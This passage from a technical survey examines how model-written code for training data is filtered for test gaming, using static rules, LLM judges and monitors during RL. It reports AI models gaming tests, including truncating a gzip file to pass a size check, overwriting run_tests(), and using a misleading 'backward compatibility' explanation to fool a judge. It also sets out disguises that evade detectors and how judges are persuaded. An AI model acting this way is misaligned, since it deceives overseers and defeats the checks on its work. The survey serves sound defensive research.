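2. No function is a stub. The rule looks for functions with an empty body, functions that only raise "not implemented", and functions that return the same constant whatever happens. To find stub branches, it has to look inside `if` statements too. It can't find a feature that the model left out entirely, since there is no text to match.
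3. No test data appears in the code. The rule collects the inputs and expected outputs from the visible tests and searches the candidate for the same *literals*, values written directly into the program.
4. No branch handles one exact test input, as in `if a == [1,2,3]: return 3`.
5. Nothing interferes with the test run. The rule looks for code that opens the test files, ends the process before the tests finish, or returns an object that claims to equal everything.
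6. The candidate leaves the tests and the test runner alone. The developer compares the list of changed files with a list of protected ones.
7. The output depends on the input. This takes *data-flow analysis*, which marks the function's parameters, follows them through assignments and conditions, and reports whether they can affect a returned value.

Security scanners vary similarly in how much analysis they do. According to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), Bandit searches the structure of a Python program, Semgrep applies patterns that follow the source code's syntax, and CodeQL stores the code in a database and tracks data between functions.

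*TestJack* uses rules like these to find suspected faults. Its auditing agent has detectors for hard-coded answers, special-cased inputs, code that checks for the test environment, tampering with the test runner, and stubs. For each suspected fault, the agent must then write a test that the candidate fails and the reference solution passes.

### Searching a syntax tree

A parser turns a program into a *syntax tree*, in which each statement is a node and its parts are the nodes below it. The guarded candidate begins with `if len(a) == 0: return 0`, which becomes an `if` node whose two parts are a comparison between `len(a)` and the literal 0 and a statement that returns the literal 0. The tree omits spacing and comments, so searching it is more reliable than searching the raw text.

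This pseudocode is a crude version of the rule against branches on exact inputs:

```
for each function F in the syntax tree:
    for each "if" statement S inside F:
        if S tests whether X == Y
           and X mentions a parameter of F
           and Y is a literal
           and the body of S only returns a literal:
            report S
```

It flags the first two lines of the guarded candidate, even though that candidate is correct. A narrower version would require X to be the parameter itself and Y to be one of the visible test inputs. This version would not flag the guarded candidate, but it would still reject a correct program that begins with `if a == []: return 0` if the empty list were among the visible tests. The developer can exempt special cases that the problem statement spells out, but then a person or a model has to read the statement.

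### The rules on the six candidates

| What the rule looks for | Candidates it flags |
|---|---|
| A syntax error | none |
| A stub, or one constant returned every time | none |
| Any number that also appears in the visible tests | all six |
| A whole input from the visible tests | lookup |
| An equality test on the input, then a constant return | guarded |
| Interference with the run, or edited tests | none |
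| Output that does not depend on the input | none |

Matching single numbers doesn't help here because all six programs and the tests contain a 1. Matching whole inputs works if the rule treats the tuple `(1,2,3)` in the lookup table as equal to the list `[1,2,3]` in the test. The crude branch rule misses the lookup table because it has no `if` statement.

The whole-input rule alone leaves five candidates, two of them correct, so precision rises from 33% to 40%. One held-out test had the same effect. Adding the crude branch rule also removes the guarded candidate, which is correct. That leaves one correct program in four, and precision falls to 25%, below the original 33%.

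Only the useless match on single numbers flags any of the rise counter, the non-strict version and the slow version. These three compute the wrong result or run too slowly, but their code looks ordinary.

Static rules are more useful when hidden tests miss bad code for the same reason visible tests do. For example, an object whose equality method always returns true will pass every hidden test if the runner compares it directly with the expected answer. A static rule can flag classes that redefine equality, or the developer can make the runner compare printed text instead.

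### Legitimate look-alikes

Many correct programs contain the patterns these rules flag. A recursive function needs a base case, such as `if n == 0: return 1` for factorials. A calendar program may store the number of days in each month. When a problem has only a few dozen possible inputs, a table of the right answers is a complete solution, even though it looks exactly like test gaming.

Abstract methods resemble stubs. A general `Shape` class may define an `area` method that raises "not implemented" so that `Circle` and `Square` have to supply their own. A rule can exempt methods marked as abstract, but not every programmer marks them.

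Models also often end a program with a short demonstration, such as `print(f([1,2,3]))`, or repeat worked examples in the function's description. Both put test inputs in the file without affecting the answer. The literal rule should therefore ignore descriptions and search only the functions that compute the result.

Edited test files are just as ambiguous. Gabor and colleagues flag any change to the test files, even when an agent deletes them only to tidy up after passing. In repository tasks, it is good practice to add a test for the bug, often in the same file that the project's developers changed. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a coding agent with 4 billion parameters, treats edits to the same test file only as a reason for closer review, because they usually add a legitimate test or update one to match changed behaviour.

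An agent is sometimes right to delete an assertion. In one SymPy task described in *FrogNano*, the functions `Min` and `Max` used to raise an error when called without arguments, and the developers' fix removes that error. An agent that rewrites the old test to expect a value is updating the test to match the fix, which doesn't weaken it. To tell whether an edit weakens a test, a reviewer has to compare it with what the correct fix does.

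### Easy disguises

A model can avoid most of these rules with little effort. Both of these functions pass the three visible tests of the running example:

```python
def by_range(a):
    if a[0] < 2:
        return 3
    if a[0] < 4:
        return 2
    return 1

def by_formula(a):
    return (7 - a[0]) // 2
```

Neither function looks beyond the first element, and both return 3 for [1,2,1,2], where the answer is 2. The first, `by_range`, checks ranges instead of exact values. The second computes the three expected answers from a formula, so it has no branch and no copied input. A rule that rejects functions that return only constants would catch `by_range`, but it would also reject every legitimate function that returns either "True" or "False". Data-flow analysis doesn't catch either function, because both outputs depend on the input.

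If the branch rule covered ranges as well as equality, it would flag the heuristic program from the first section that prints 0 for every input above three. It would also flag more legitimate code that resembles a special case, such as the base case `if n <= 1: return 1`.

Some gaming contains no pattern that a general rule could match. In one *TestJack* example, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to write compressed snapshots, and the test checked only that one compressed file was smaller than another. When it was not, the model's program cut bytes off the end until it was, which left an invalid gzip file. Cutting a sequence short is an ordinary operation. The model explained the line's purpose in a comment, "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible", but a syntax tree does not include comments.

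If a developer uses the same static rules in every round of rejection sampling, the rules will remove plain lookup tables but miss disguised ones. Disguised lookup tables will then make up a larger share of the accepted programs than of the model's original output. Hidden tests are less prone to this problem because disguising a lookup table doesn't change which answers it gets wrong.

### What undecidability rules out

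*The Verification Horizon* cites Rice's theorem, which applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. Two examples are whether a function returns the length of the longest rising run and whether its output depends on its input. Any rule that always answers yes or no to such a question must therefore be wrong about some programs.

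This still leaves room for many practical rules. Questions about a program's text are decidable, so a rule can always determine whether the program contains the list [1,2,3] or changes a test file. A rule about behaviour can be designed to err in only one direction. For example, data-flow analysis can reject a function only when it finds no path from the input to the output. It will then accept `return 0 * len(a)`, which always returns 0, but it won't reject a function whose output does vary with the input. A stricter rule could accept only programs that it can prove correct, but it would reject many good ones.

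The theorem also does not apply once the inputs and the running time are limited. If the integers in the running example had a fixed range, a developer could in principle run a candidate on every valid list and stop each run at the time limit. In practice there are too many lists to run, but that is a limit of computing resources. For most candidates, ambiguity is a bigger obstacle than undecidability, because the same table of answers may be gaming in one task and a sound solution in another.

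### Measured error rates and cost

No study appears to report both the detection rate and the false-reject rate of rules against stubs, copied literals and special-case branches on a representative sample of model-written code. The nearest figures are for broader sets of rules. A perfect score on the examples a developer used to tune a detector would not show how well it works on new programs, which may use other tricks.

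*FrogNano* reports the clearest false-alarm figure. Its deliberately broad rules searched the commands, patches, test edits and final claims from 2,499 runs on SWE-bench Verified and flagged 546 of them. A language model confirmed only 31 of the flagged runs as attempts at gaming, a precision of 5.7%. Typical false alarms were runs that read the project's history to find when a bug appeared, downloaded data linked in the issue, added tests or wrote ordinary boundary conditions.

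Used as a gate, these rules would have discarded 22% of the runs to remove the 1.2% that the model confirmed. If all the unconfirmed runs were honest, the false-reject rate was about 21%, and a developer would need about 26% more runs to keep the same number of honest ones. The detection rate is unknown, because the model reviewed only flagged runs. Many of the confirmed attempts involved altered tests or searches for later versions of the project, so the figures are weak evidence about stubs or lookup tables in particular.

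Precision can be much higher when a static match is only part of the evidence, because the matched code may never run, or the program may be correct anyway. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) counted a program as gaming only if it matched a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter run of the same tests. They inspected 400 such programs by hand and confirmed every one. The sample covered two tricks, early exit and altered test reports, and doesn't show how much gaming the method misses. Some of their models also hard-coded test answers, which the detector did not cover.

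That method is better suited to studying gaming than to filtering training data. It clears a correct program that also contains an early exit, and a model trained on that program would learn to write the exit.

Static rules for detecting vulnerabilities have similar problems. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* notes that most tools of this kind raise many false alarms, and that Semgrep's and CodeQL's verdicts on model-written code often differ from experts' verdicts.

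Static checks take almost no computing time. If parsing a short program and searching its tree takes a millisecond, checking eight candidates for each of the 26,600 problems in HARDTESTS takes less than four minutes, compared with about 300 processor-hours for running the tests. Data-flow analysis of a whole repository takes longer. The greater demand is on people's time, since each rule needs exemptions and somebody has to look at what it rejects.

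A developer can therefore use broad rules only to choose which candidates to examine more closely. *FrogNano* sent 546 runs to a language model instead of 2,499, a reduction of 78%. This lowers recall, because a candidate that no rule flags may get no further review. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) instead has Claude Sonnet 5 judge every run in its checks on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild an existing program without copying it. The model also receives any matches from text searches for signs of copying, such as the original's copyright notice.

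### Static filters in published pipelines

Syntax checks are common. *Seed-Coder* (2025), on a family of code models, uses the parser Tree-sitter to remove answers with syntax errors, then has a language model score the rest for correctness. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a check that code compiles, and *TailSFT* (2026) discards Python solutions that do not parse.

Some developers also use a *linter*, a tool that warns about poor style and likely mistakes. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) first compiled about 41 million Python files from a public collection and dropped the 9.7% that failed, then removed files with a linter score below 7.0. The compiler followed the rules of Python 3.10, so a correct Python 2 program could fail. A linter score measures tidiness, so a tidy lookup table like the one in the running example can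 pass.

Filters for coding agents also check what the agent does during a run. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected over a million runs in which the teacher model was not allowed to execute the project's code. A parser checked every command and discarded the 35% of runs in which the model tried to do so. Further rules dropped runs in which the model changed nothing, made repeated editing errors or modified any file that the developers' test patch also modified. This left about 600,000 runs.

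The simple, strict rule on test files probably rejects a fair number of honest runs, judging by the evidence in *FrogNano*, especially in the smaller second collection, where the instructions told the agent to create tests. Ludwig and colleagues could tolerate losing these runs in the large collection because they kept only two runs per task. But they did not require the fixes to pass the tests in either collection, and the static rules could not catch wrong code that looked normal.

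*ZGCM-1* (2026) applies a similar gate to runs without execution. Each run must contain a patch and must not claim that a test passed when the agent never ran it. The gate rejected 3,554 runs (about 1.3%) and left 277,298. A quality score then reduced these to 30,000, so it affected the training set far more than the gate did.

Published descriptions of filters for stubs and hard-coded answers are much harder to find. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which builds practice tasks for agents that operate a computer, applies static rules to the scoring code that a model writes for each task. It rejects code that sets a variable to "True" and then awards points because the variable is true, or that awards points merely because a file exists. The model receives the matched pattern as feedback and tries again. This seems a good use of static rules, because a stub in the scoring code would affect every candidate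 for that task.

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCurate*, point out that hand-written rules catch only behaviour that somebody specified in advance. In their system, a language model revises the filter and may repair or remove rules that fire on almost no runs or almost all of them. That makes sense for ranking runs by quality, but a rule meant to catch test gaming may be working as intended even if it fires only once in a hundred runs.

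In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) found that filtering solutions by execution lowered their benchmark scores, so they chose variety of problems over correct solutions.

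## Review by a language model

A static rule flags the guarded candidate because the rule can't take the problem statement into account. A language model can read the problem statement along with the code and see that the task requires 0 when the list is empty. A *judge* is a language model that a developer uses to assess a candidate or a task. Given the six candidates from the first section, a good judge could reject the lookup table, notice that `>=` contradicts the word "strictly", and work out that the brute-force version is too slow for 100,000 integers, all without test inputs. But it can also miss all three faults or reject a correct program, because its verdict isn't checked against what the program does when it runs.

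### The code, the run and the task

Developers use judges on three different things: the finished code, the record of how a model produced it, and the task with its tests.

Like a static rule, a judge can find faults in code that no test runs. It can also use comments as evidence, such as Gemini's comment that it was forcing a file to be smaller. And it can reject a program that gives all the right answers but contains an early exit or a rewritten test function, which running the code would never expose.

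The record of a coding agent's run lists the commands it executed, the files it opened and edited, and the pages it fetched, so it can reveal that the agent copied a correct fix from the web or claimed to have run tests it never ran.

When every candidate fails a test, running more candidates doesn't show whether the candidates or the test is at fault. A language model judge can compare the test with the instructions and see that the test requires something the instructions don't mention. Each verdict applies to all of a task's candidates, so the review takes little compute per candidate, but a wrong verdict affects every one of them.

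### Short contest programs

The EVILGENIE benchmark compares judges with held-out tests on the same submissions. Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Three agents attempted every problem: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each had ten minutes and full access to the folder, and none was told about the held-out tests.

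The judges saw only the problem statement and the final program, and classed each program as gaming, heuristic or legitimate. A person then reviewed every submission flagged by any of five judges, by the held-out tests or by a check for edited test files. The reviewer also looked at programs that GPT-5 called heuristic even though they had passed every test. This came to 27 cases.

The table shows how well GPT-5 judged the 308 submissions by Codex and Claude Code. The paper reports 12 gaming cases, but its detailed results add up to the 11 shown here.

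| | 145 problems with sound tests | 9 problems with faulty tests |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 290 | 18 |
| Gaming cases | 4 | 7 |
| Gaming that GPT-5 caught | 4 | 5 |
| Gaming that GPT-5 missed | 0 | 2 |
| Other submissions that GPT-5 flagged | 1 | 2 |

GPT-5 caught every known case of gaming on the sound problems, but there were only four. A judge that misses one case in five would still catch all four about 41% of the time. The reviewers only spot-checked the submissions that nothing had flagged, so the count leaves out any gaming that got past all five judges and the other detectors.

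Two of GPT-5's three false alarms were programs that calculated the right answer and then hard-coded the number of decimals the test required. The third was a heuristic solution that GPT-5 classified as gaming, though a training filter should reject such a solution anyway. Both misses involved an incorrect test. In one, the task required positive integers, but the test's expected output for the input 27 was "3 0", and the agent added a special case to print it. GPT-5 couldn't see the tests, so the special case probably looked like an honest mistake.

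Across all three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test. Seven gamed the tests, three were heuristic solutions and four were honest attempts. Of the honest attempts, three were too slow and one missed an edge case. Gabor and colleagues treat these four as false alarms by the held-out tests. GPT-5 classified them as legitimate, so a developer filtering training data would have to prompt the judge to check for correctness as well as gaming.

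The held-out tests also let some bad programs through. On the sound problems, 70 of Claude Code's submissions passed the visible tests. If the unflagged ones that passed every test were correct, 61 of the 70 were fit to train on, a precision of 87%. The held-out tests removed six of the nine bad programs and raised precision to 95%. The other three were heuristic solutions that passed because the problem's tests covered too few kinds of input. They were found because GPT-5 labeled them "heuristic", so the number of similar programs it overlooked is unknown. GPT-5 also gave that label to one correct program, which contained a parameter that affected only its speed.

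These are favourable conditions for a judge. A contest problem is self-contained, and the program is usually short enough to read in one go.

### Larger projects and longer records

Judges are much worse at detecting cheating in repository code. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the instructions, so any run that passes must have broken the instructions, and no human labels are needed. Judges detected cheating in 86–89% of 193 passing runs from LiveCodeBench. On 2,371 passing runs from SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4 detected only 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 57–65%.

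If 10% of the runs that pass the tests are gamed, a judge that rejects half of those and no honest ones still leaves 5.3% of the accepted runs gamed. The study doesn't establish how many honest runs its judges would reject. Zhong and colleagues also tried the judges on 2,300 passing runs with the original SWE-bench tests, but most of the flagged runs they inspected were real cheating.

One missed case shows how an agent's explanation can mislead a judge. The task was to make Django's MySQL code use the current names of two settings instead of the deprecated ones. The altered test required the deprecated name to win when both were present. The agent wrote code that did this and called it "backward compatibility". The judge accepted this explanation because the code did support both names. Preferring the deprecated name defeats the purpose of the task, but to see this the judge would have had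 to disregard the explanation and compare the change with the instructions.

Impossible tasks may produce more such excuses than ordinary ones, since the agent has to reconcile two contradictory demands. The judges are also models from 2025, and newer ones should do better, but results from early 2026 were not much more encouraging. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested judges on 517 conversations between users and coding agents, about half of them honest. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations and three software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one conversation at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the two classes. Random guessing on an evenly split set would score about 50%.

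Comparing runs suits rejection sampling, which already produces several candidates per problem. However, Deshpande and colleagues found that comparison works better when most of the runs in a group are honest. On a hard problem where most of the passing candidates cheat, the judge has few honest ones to compare them with. Models also had more trouble detecting gaming that depends on the meaning of the task than gaming visible in the form of the code.

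Filtering with a language model judge can even make the data worse. In an experiment in *BenchShield* (2026), a model read the task, the record of the run and the reported outcome for 40 runs. By majority vote over three trials, it accepted 65% of the gamed runs but only 37.5% of the honest ones. A filter based on these verdicts would multiply the odds of honest to gamed code by 0.58. The sample is small, but a plausible reason for the poor result is that the model could see what the agent tried but not the code that scored the run, which determines whether the attempt could affect the result.

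### Faults that do not exist

A judge asked to find faults may invent some. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject correct code because they add requirements the task doesn't contain, give too much weight to edge cases, or assert a vague "logic error" without evidence. The paper's remedy uses the judge's own proposed correction:

1. When the judge rejects a program, it must also supply a fixed version.
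2. The system runs the original and the fixed version on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs that follow the specification.
3. If the two agree, the system overturns the rejection.

Suppose a judge rejects the `linear` function because it has no special case for an empty list. The "fixed" version adds one, but both versions return 0 for an empty list and agree on every other input, so the rejection doesn't stand. If the judge rejects the non-strict version and changes `>=` to `>`, the two versions will return different results on an input with a tie, and the rejection stands. Without such an input, the system would wrongly accept the non-strict version. The paper reports this weakness on QuixBugs, a set of small faulty programs whose tests are often shallow.

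### Judging the task

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team used a judge to find tasks whose tests do not match the instructions. The tasks come from code changes on GitHub, and some can't reasonably be solved from their instructions. In one, the whole instruction is "do-while loop", but the tests also require two operators that the instruction doesn't mention. Another refers to comments in a private Slack channel. In a third, the test requires a misspelled message.

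The judge is an agent that can explore the repository, run commands and read the tests. It gives separate verdicts on whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it, and the team takes a majority vote over several runs. The table compares three versions of the judge with human labels on whether the tests match the instruction.

| What the judge receives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
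| Task, repository and tests | 73.5% | 76.6% |
| Also worked examples | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| Also the developers' fix | 75.9% | 87.2% |

Precision here appears to mean the share of approved tasks whose tests really matched, and recall the share of matching tasks that the judge approved. The last row is consistent with 41 correct approvals out of 54, with 47 matching tasks in the benchmark. If so, about a quarter of the approved tasks still had unsuitable tests. Judging the instruction's clarity was easier, with 100% precision and 83.1% recall for the same version.

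Filtering tasks this way improved reinforcement learning on two of three repository benchmarks and made little difference on the third. The judge also rated tasks as low quality much more often when a model had never solved them. A developer who keeps only difficult tasks may therefore be selecting for bad tests.

### Watching the runs

The Qwen team also monitored the agent during reinforcement learning. The monitor compares each run's commands, network access, version-history searches and edits with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original code change on GitHub. A match lowers the reward. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of runs and adds any new shortcuts it finds to the list.

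The team compared training with and without the monitor and averaged the results over three versions of SWE-bench. The share of attempts that passed the tests and triggered the monitor was 28.57% without monitoring and 0.56% with it. The share that passed without triggering the monitor was 40.22% without monitoring and 60.53% with it. The total pass rate was therefore lower with monitoring, at about 61% compared with 69%.

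Those figures suggest that the model replaced many shortcuts with real solutions, but the monitor that scored the model had also shaped its training. A model that learned shortcuts missing from the list would count as clean. An independent review of the passing runs would show how far the 0.56% figure reflects real solutions rather than shortcuts the monitor missed.

### Filtering whole projects with an evaluator

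In the team's closest experiment to ordinary data filtering, the generator receives a specification and writes a whole repository from scratch. An evaluating agent turns the specification into a checklist, tests the repository against it and gives an overall score, with 8 as the passing mark.

The first versions of the evaluator often read the code without running it, or tested single functions in a project that couldn't start. Sometimes they repaired the generator's bugs before scoring, or explained away a failing test. The team revised the instructions to forbid this and checked the scores against the original projects' test suites on 104 tasks. Each task had up to four repositories, and the evaluator's top choice was the best one 57.9% of the time with the first revised prompt and 67.4% with the fourth. The figure fell to 59.6% with a fifth version, which had more detailed rules.

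Claude Opus 4.7 gave passing marks to some repositories that did not fully work. Those it scored at 8 or above averaged only 0.615 on the original tests. Raising the threshold to 10 increased the average to 0.721 but cut the number of accepted repositories from 139 to 30.

For the training experiment, an in-house model wrote repositories from specifications based on public GitHub projects. Simple rules removed empty, broken and timed-out results, which left 19,050 runs. The same model then evaluated these runs and passed about half. The team fine-tuned Qwen 3.6 Turbo, which scored 11.41 before training, on three datasets.

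| Training data | Runs | 150 steps | 300 steps | 426–450 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 9,139 | 20.29 | 21.22 | 21.61 | – |
| Passed the evaluator | 9,139 | 19.58 | 22.43 | 23.52 | – |
| Everything | 19,050 | 20.78 | 23.14 | 21.15 | 24.75 |

At equal size, the filtered data beat the random sample by 1.91 points at the end of training, although it was behind at 150 steps. The full set, with more training, did best. The filter therefore helped choose what to keep when the amount of data was fixed, but discarding half the data did not improve results in itself.

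The 1.91 points may be partly noise. The scores are averages over three runs, but the model trained on everything lost 2 points between two checkpoints and then gained 3.6. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) offers some independent support for judges as filters. In that paper, choosing solutions for fine-tuning with a judge worked about as well as choosing them with a structured test suite, and better than choosing them with minimal tests.

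### Selection for persuading the judge

A judge that works in the first round of filtering may get worse in later ones. The argument has four premises:

1. The judge makes systematic mistakes. Some features, such as a confident comment, make it more likely to accept a wrong program.
2. The candidates differ in how much they have of these features.
3. Fine-tuning on the accepted programs makes their features more common in the next round.
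4. The same judge filters every round.

If all four hold, wrong programs become more persuasive with each round, even without any intent to deceive. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of plain wrong programs and 30% of persuasive ones, and 10% of wrong programs are persuasive at first. If each new model reproduces the mix of wrong programs accepted in the previous round, the persuasive share rises to 25% after one round, 50% after two and 75% after three.

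Correct programs can still spread faster than persuasive wrong ones. If half of the original candidates are correct and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones, only about 2% of the mix is still wrong after two rounds. The danger that wrong programs take over is greatest on problems the model can't solve, because every program the judge can accept is wrong. It is also serious when the judge rejects so many correct programs that persuasive wrong ones are more likely to be accepted.

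Good evidence supports the first premise, including the "backward compatibility" excuse. The Qwen team found another example when it rewarded models using judges that read the code and screenshots of web pages. The models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised the scores the judges gave.

Most evidence for the whole argument comes from reinforcement learning, where a model gets feedback far more often than in a few rounds of rejection sampling. The post *Steering RL Training* describes experiments with Qwen3-4B, a small model, on LeetCode problems. The model could cheat by defining its own version of `run_tests()`, the function that checked its answers. It cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers before training, and cheated in about 79% after training without any safeguard.

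One safeguard in these experiments was *screening*, which removes flagged answers before they affect the model. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave a one-digit verdict without reasoning. It identified gaming with 67% accuracy in preliminary tests, but this fell to about 50% during training. Two of the three runs with screening ended with the model gaming the tests. Lowering the reward for flagged answers worked better with the same judge, but a filter for stored data has no direct equivalent to this penalty, because a rejected program is left out of the training data.

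In one of the failed runs, the model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long answers. The judge began to reject nearly everything, including honest work, and almost all of the few answers it accepted were gamed. This is consistent with selection for persuasive code, but with only three runs, it could also have happened by chance because the judge was weak. The judge's prompt already included an instruction not to trust comments in the code.

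When the experimenters screened with the true labels instead of a judge, the trained model still gamed the tests in 0.9% of cases, compared with almost none when they used the true labels to lower the reward. The gaming probably persisted because screening kept correct answers that also overwrote `run_tests()`. A filter should therefore reject even correct programs if they contain an attempt to game the tests.

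In a follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) repeated each setting ten times. When a judge penalised gaming, gamed programs came with more explanatory text, and the judge was slightly less accurate on programs with such text. A judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training.

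#### Replies to the argument

A developer can change the judge between rounds, which removes the fourth premise. Wong and colleagues simulated judges that made random mistakes. These judges suppressed gaming at least as well as real judges of similar or higher accuracy, because a model can't learn to exploit random mistakes. But a new judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the old one. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), GLM-5.2 filtered a set of agent runs, and GPT-6 Sol agreed with it on 91 of 100 sampled runs. If the two models were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would be wrong about 5% of the time. If they shared most of their mistakes, the error rate could be far higher with the same agreement.

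Another response is to base the verdict on running the code. The Qwen team replaced its screenshot judge with one that sees a recording of a browser clicking through the page, and the code stopped getting longer. Better artwork could fool another judge, which scored small games, until a check that the game launches replaced that judge. In the SWE-Gym audit, a test counted as faulty only after it had rejected a patch that someone could inspect. Execution limits how much a persuasive comment can affect the verdict, but the judge may still choose easy tests, and it won't find a failing one if the program convinces it that there is nothing to look for.

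Deleting comments and explanations before the judge reads the code is simpler, but it also removes any that admit a fault in the code, like the comment in the program that printed 0 for large inputs.

People can also check a random sample of the accepted programs. If 5% are bad, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one bad program. Repeating this check every round shows whether the judge is getting worse. The training process can't easily adapt to the check, because it doesn't decide which programs are used for training. Human reviewers can be persuaded too, so they should run the programs as well as read them.

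### Tokens and cost

A judge's cost depends mostly on how much it reads. The estimates below assume eight candidates per task and illustrative prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens.

| Object of review | Tokens per candidate | Cost per candidate | 26,600 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished contest program | 2,000 in, 700 out | $0.0055 | $1,200 |
| Record of an agent's run | 20,000 in, 700 out | $0.024 | $5,000 |
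| Task, with three agent votes | 280,000 in | $0.28 | $60,000 |

The first row is based on the EVILGENIE judge, whose instructions are about 500 tokens long. The rest of the input is the problem and the program. A one-digit verdict like the one in *Steering RL Training* needs almost no output, but a judge that reasons at length before answering could easily cost several times as much. The second row is based on the study by Deshpande and colleagues, which limited a comparison to ten conversations because of models' 200,000-token limits. Long repository runs can far exceed 20,000 tokens.

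The Qwen task judge takes 27 turns on average, and each turn resends all the earlier ones. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, one review uses about 756,000 input tokens and three votes use 2.3 million, which comes to $2.27 per task. Providers often charge less for repeated text, so the real cost could be much lower. The developer pays for these votes once per task, so generating 80 candidates instead of eight would lower the cost per candidate to about 3 cents.

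## What filter errors do to the model trained on the data

A stricter filter costs money and discards some good programs, so it is only worth using if it improves the trained model. Comparing two filters directly rarely shows whether stricter checking helped, because the stricter filter usually accepts fewer programs and a different mix of problems, and either difference could change the result. Zhou and colleagues, whose Godot games appeared in the first section, separated these effects by training on sets of equal size.

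### Training sets of equal size

Their main comparison used introductory problems from APPS. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 300 solutions, and this model solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems in a single attempt. It then wrote candidate solutions for the 1,500 training problems mentioned in the first section, from which the researchers built three sets of 1,300 programs. The first set contained programs that passed every test, the second contained programs that passed at least half of the tests but not all, and the third contained programs that parsed but failed at least one test.

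They trained the same starting model on each set with the same settings, and repeated this with eight random seeds.

| Training set | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.4% | 41.5% |
| Passes all tests | 25.5% | 44.8% |
| Passes half or more, but not all | 22.5% | 41.0% |
| Parses, but fails a test | 20.3% | 38.3% |

Training on code that merely parsed did not improve the model's single-attempt accuracy, and it reduced the number of problems the model could solve in eight attempts. Training on code that passed all the tests gave the best results with every seed.

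Comparing the strict set with the half-pass set exaggerates the benefit of a strict filter, because the half-pass set leaves out every program that passes all the tests. A real filter with a 50% threshold would keep those programs. Zhou and colleagues also built the set that such a filter would produce, in which about 58% of programs passed every test. The strict set led it by only 0.98 points.

### The price of precision and recall

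The researchers varied only precision. They kept the same problems and the same number of programs per problem, but replaced some passing programs with failing ones for the same problem. They trained on each mixture with 23 seeds.

| Share of programs that pass all tests | Gain in accuracy (points) | Gain if proportional to the share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | – |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
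| 50% | 3.59 | 3.69 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The gains fell almost exactly in proportion to precision. A set in which half the programs passed gave about half the benefit of a clean one.

Precision doesn't fully explain the gains, though. The clean set here produced a gain of 7.39 points, while the all-tests set in the earlier comparison produced 5.15, even though both contained 1,300 programs that passed every test. Much of the gap is probably due to a difference in how many programs came from each problem. The filter with the 50% threshold had a precision of only 58% but delivered about 81% of the strict filter's gain, perhaps because it could draw on more problems.

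Another experiment compared the effects of false accepts and false rejects. The researchers sampled 48 candidates per problem and built sets of 944 programs, always with the same number from each problem. Replacing a quarter of the programs with failing ones lowered accuracy by 1.58 points (95% interval 0.95 to 2.23). Hiding three quarters of the correct candidates before choosing the 944 changed accuracy by −0.03 points, with an interval from −0.74 to +0.63. A mixture of both errors lowered accuracy by 0.87 points, about as much as expected from its false accepts alone.

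A failing program might harm the model by teaching it something wrong, or only by taking the place of a correct program. To test this, Zhou and colleagues reran the experiment, starting from the same 944 passing programs and changing 236 of them.

| What happened to the 236 programs | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Replaced with failing programs | −2.17 |
| Removed | −0.91 |
| Replaced with copies of the remaining programs | +0.40 |

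Only the loss from failing programs is clearly different from zero. Adding the failing programs was 1.27 points worse than leaving their places empty, even though the smaller set gave the model less training. In this setting, a developer with too few good programs would do better to train on a smaller set than to fill the gaps with doubtful ones.

False rejects did no harm here because enough correct programs remained for every problem. Suppose a filter accepts each correct program with 25% probability. A problem with ten correct candidates loses all of them about 6% of the time, but a problem with one loses it 75% of the time. Low recall therefore does the most damage on hard problems, which have few correct candidates. Real filters also tend to make the same error on all of a problem's candidates, as when hidden tests require an error message that the problem doesn't specify, so sampling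 more candidates may not help.

The developer also has to replace the correct programs that the filter rejects. At 25% recall, filling the same training set takes four times as many correct candidates as it would if the filter kept them all. Zhou and colleagues found that extra sampling was worthwhile only with a precise filter. Going from eight candidates per problem to 32 raised accuracy by 1.62 points with the all-tests filter, but by only 0.31 points with the half-pass filter, a gain not statistically distinguishable from zero. The all-tests filter with eight candidates beat the half-pass filter with 32 by 1.78 points.

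### Games that start and games that look good

The Godot experiment used a cruder test of correctness, whether a generated game starts without errors. After three rounds of filtering and training, the share of games that passed rose from 8.8% to 42.2% on 25 tasks from four genres the model had not trained on. Repeating the three rounds with other seeds gave an average of 43.7%.

The researchers then reran the first round with different additions to the reference projects.

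| Projects added in the first round | Games that start |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
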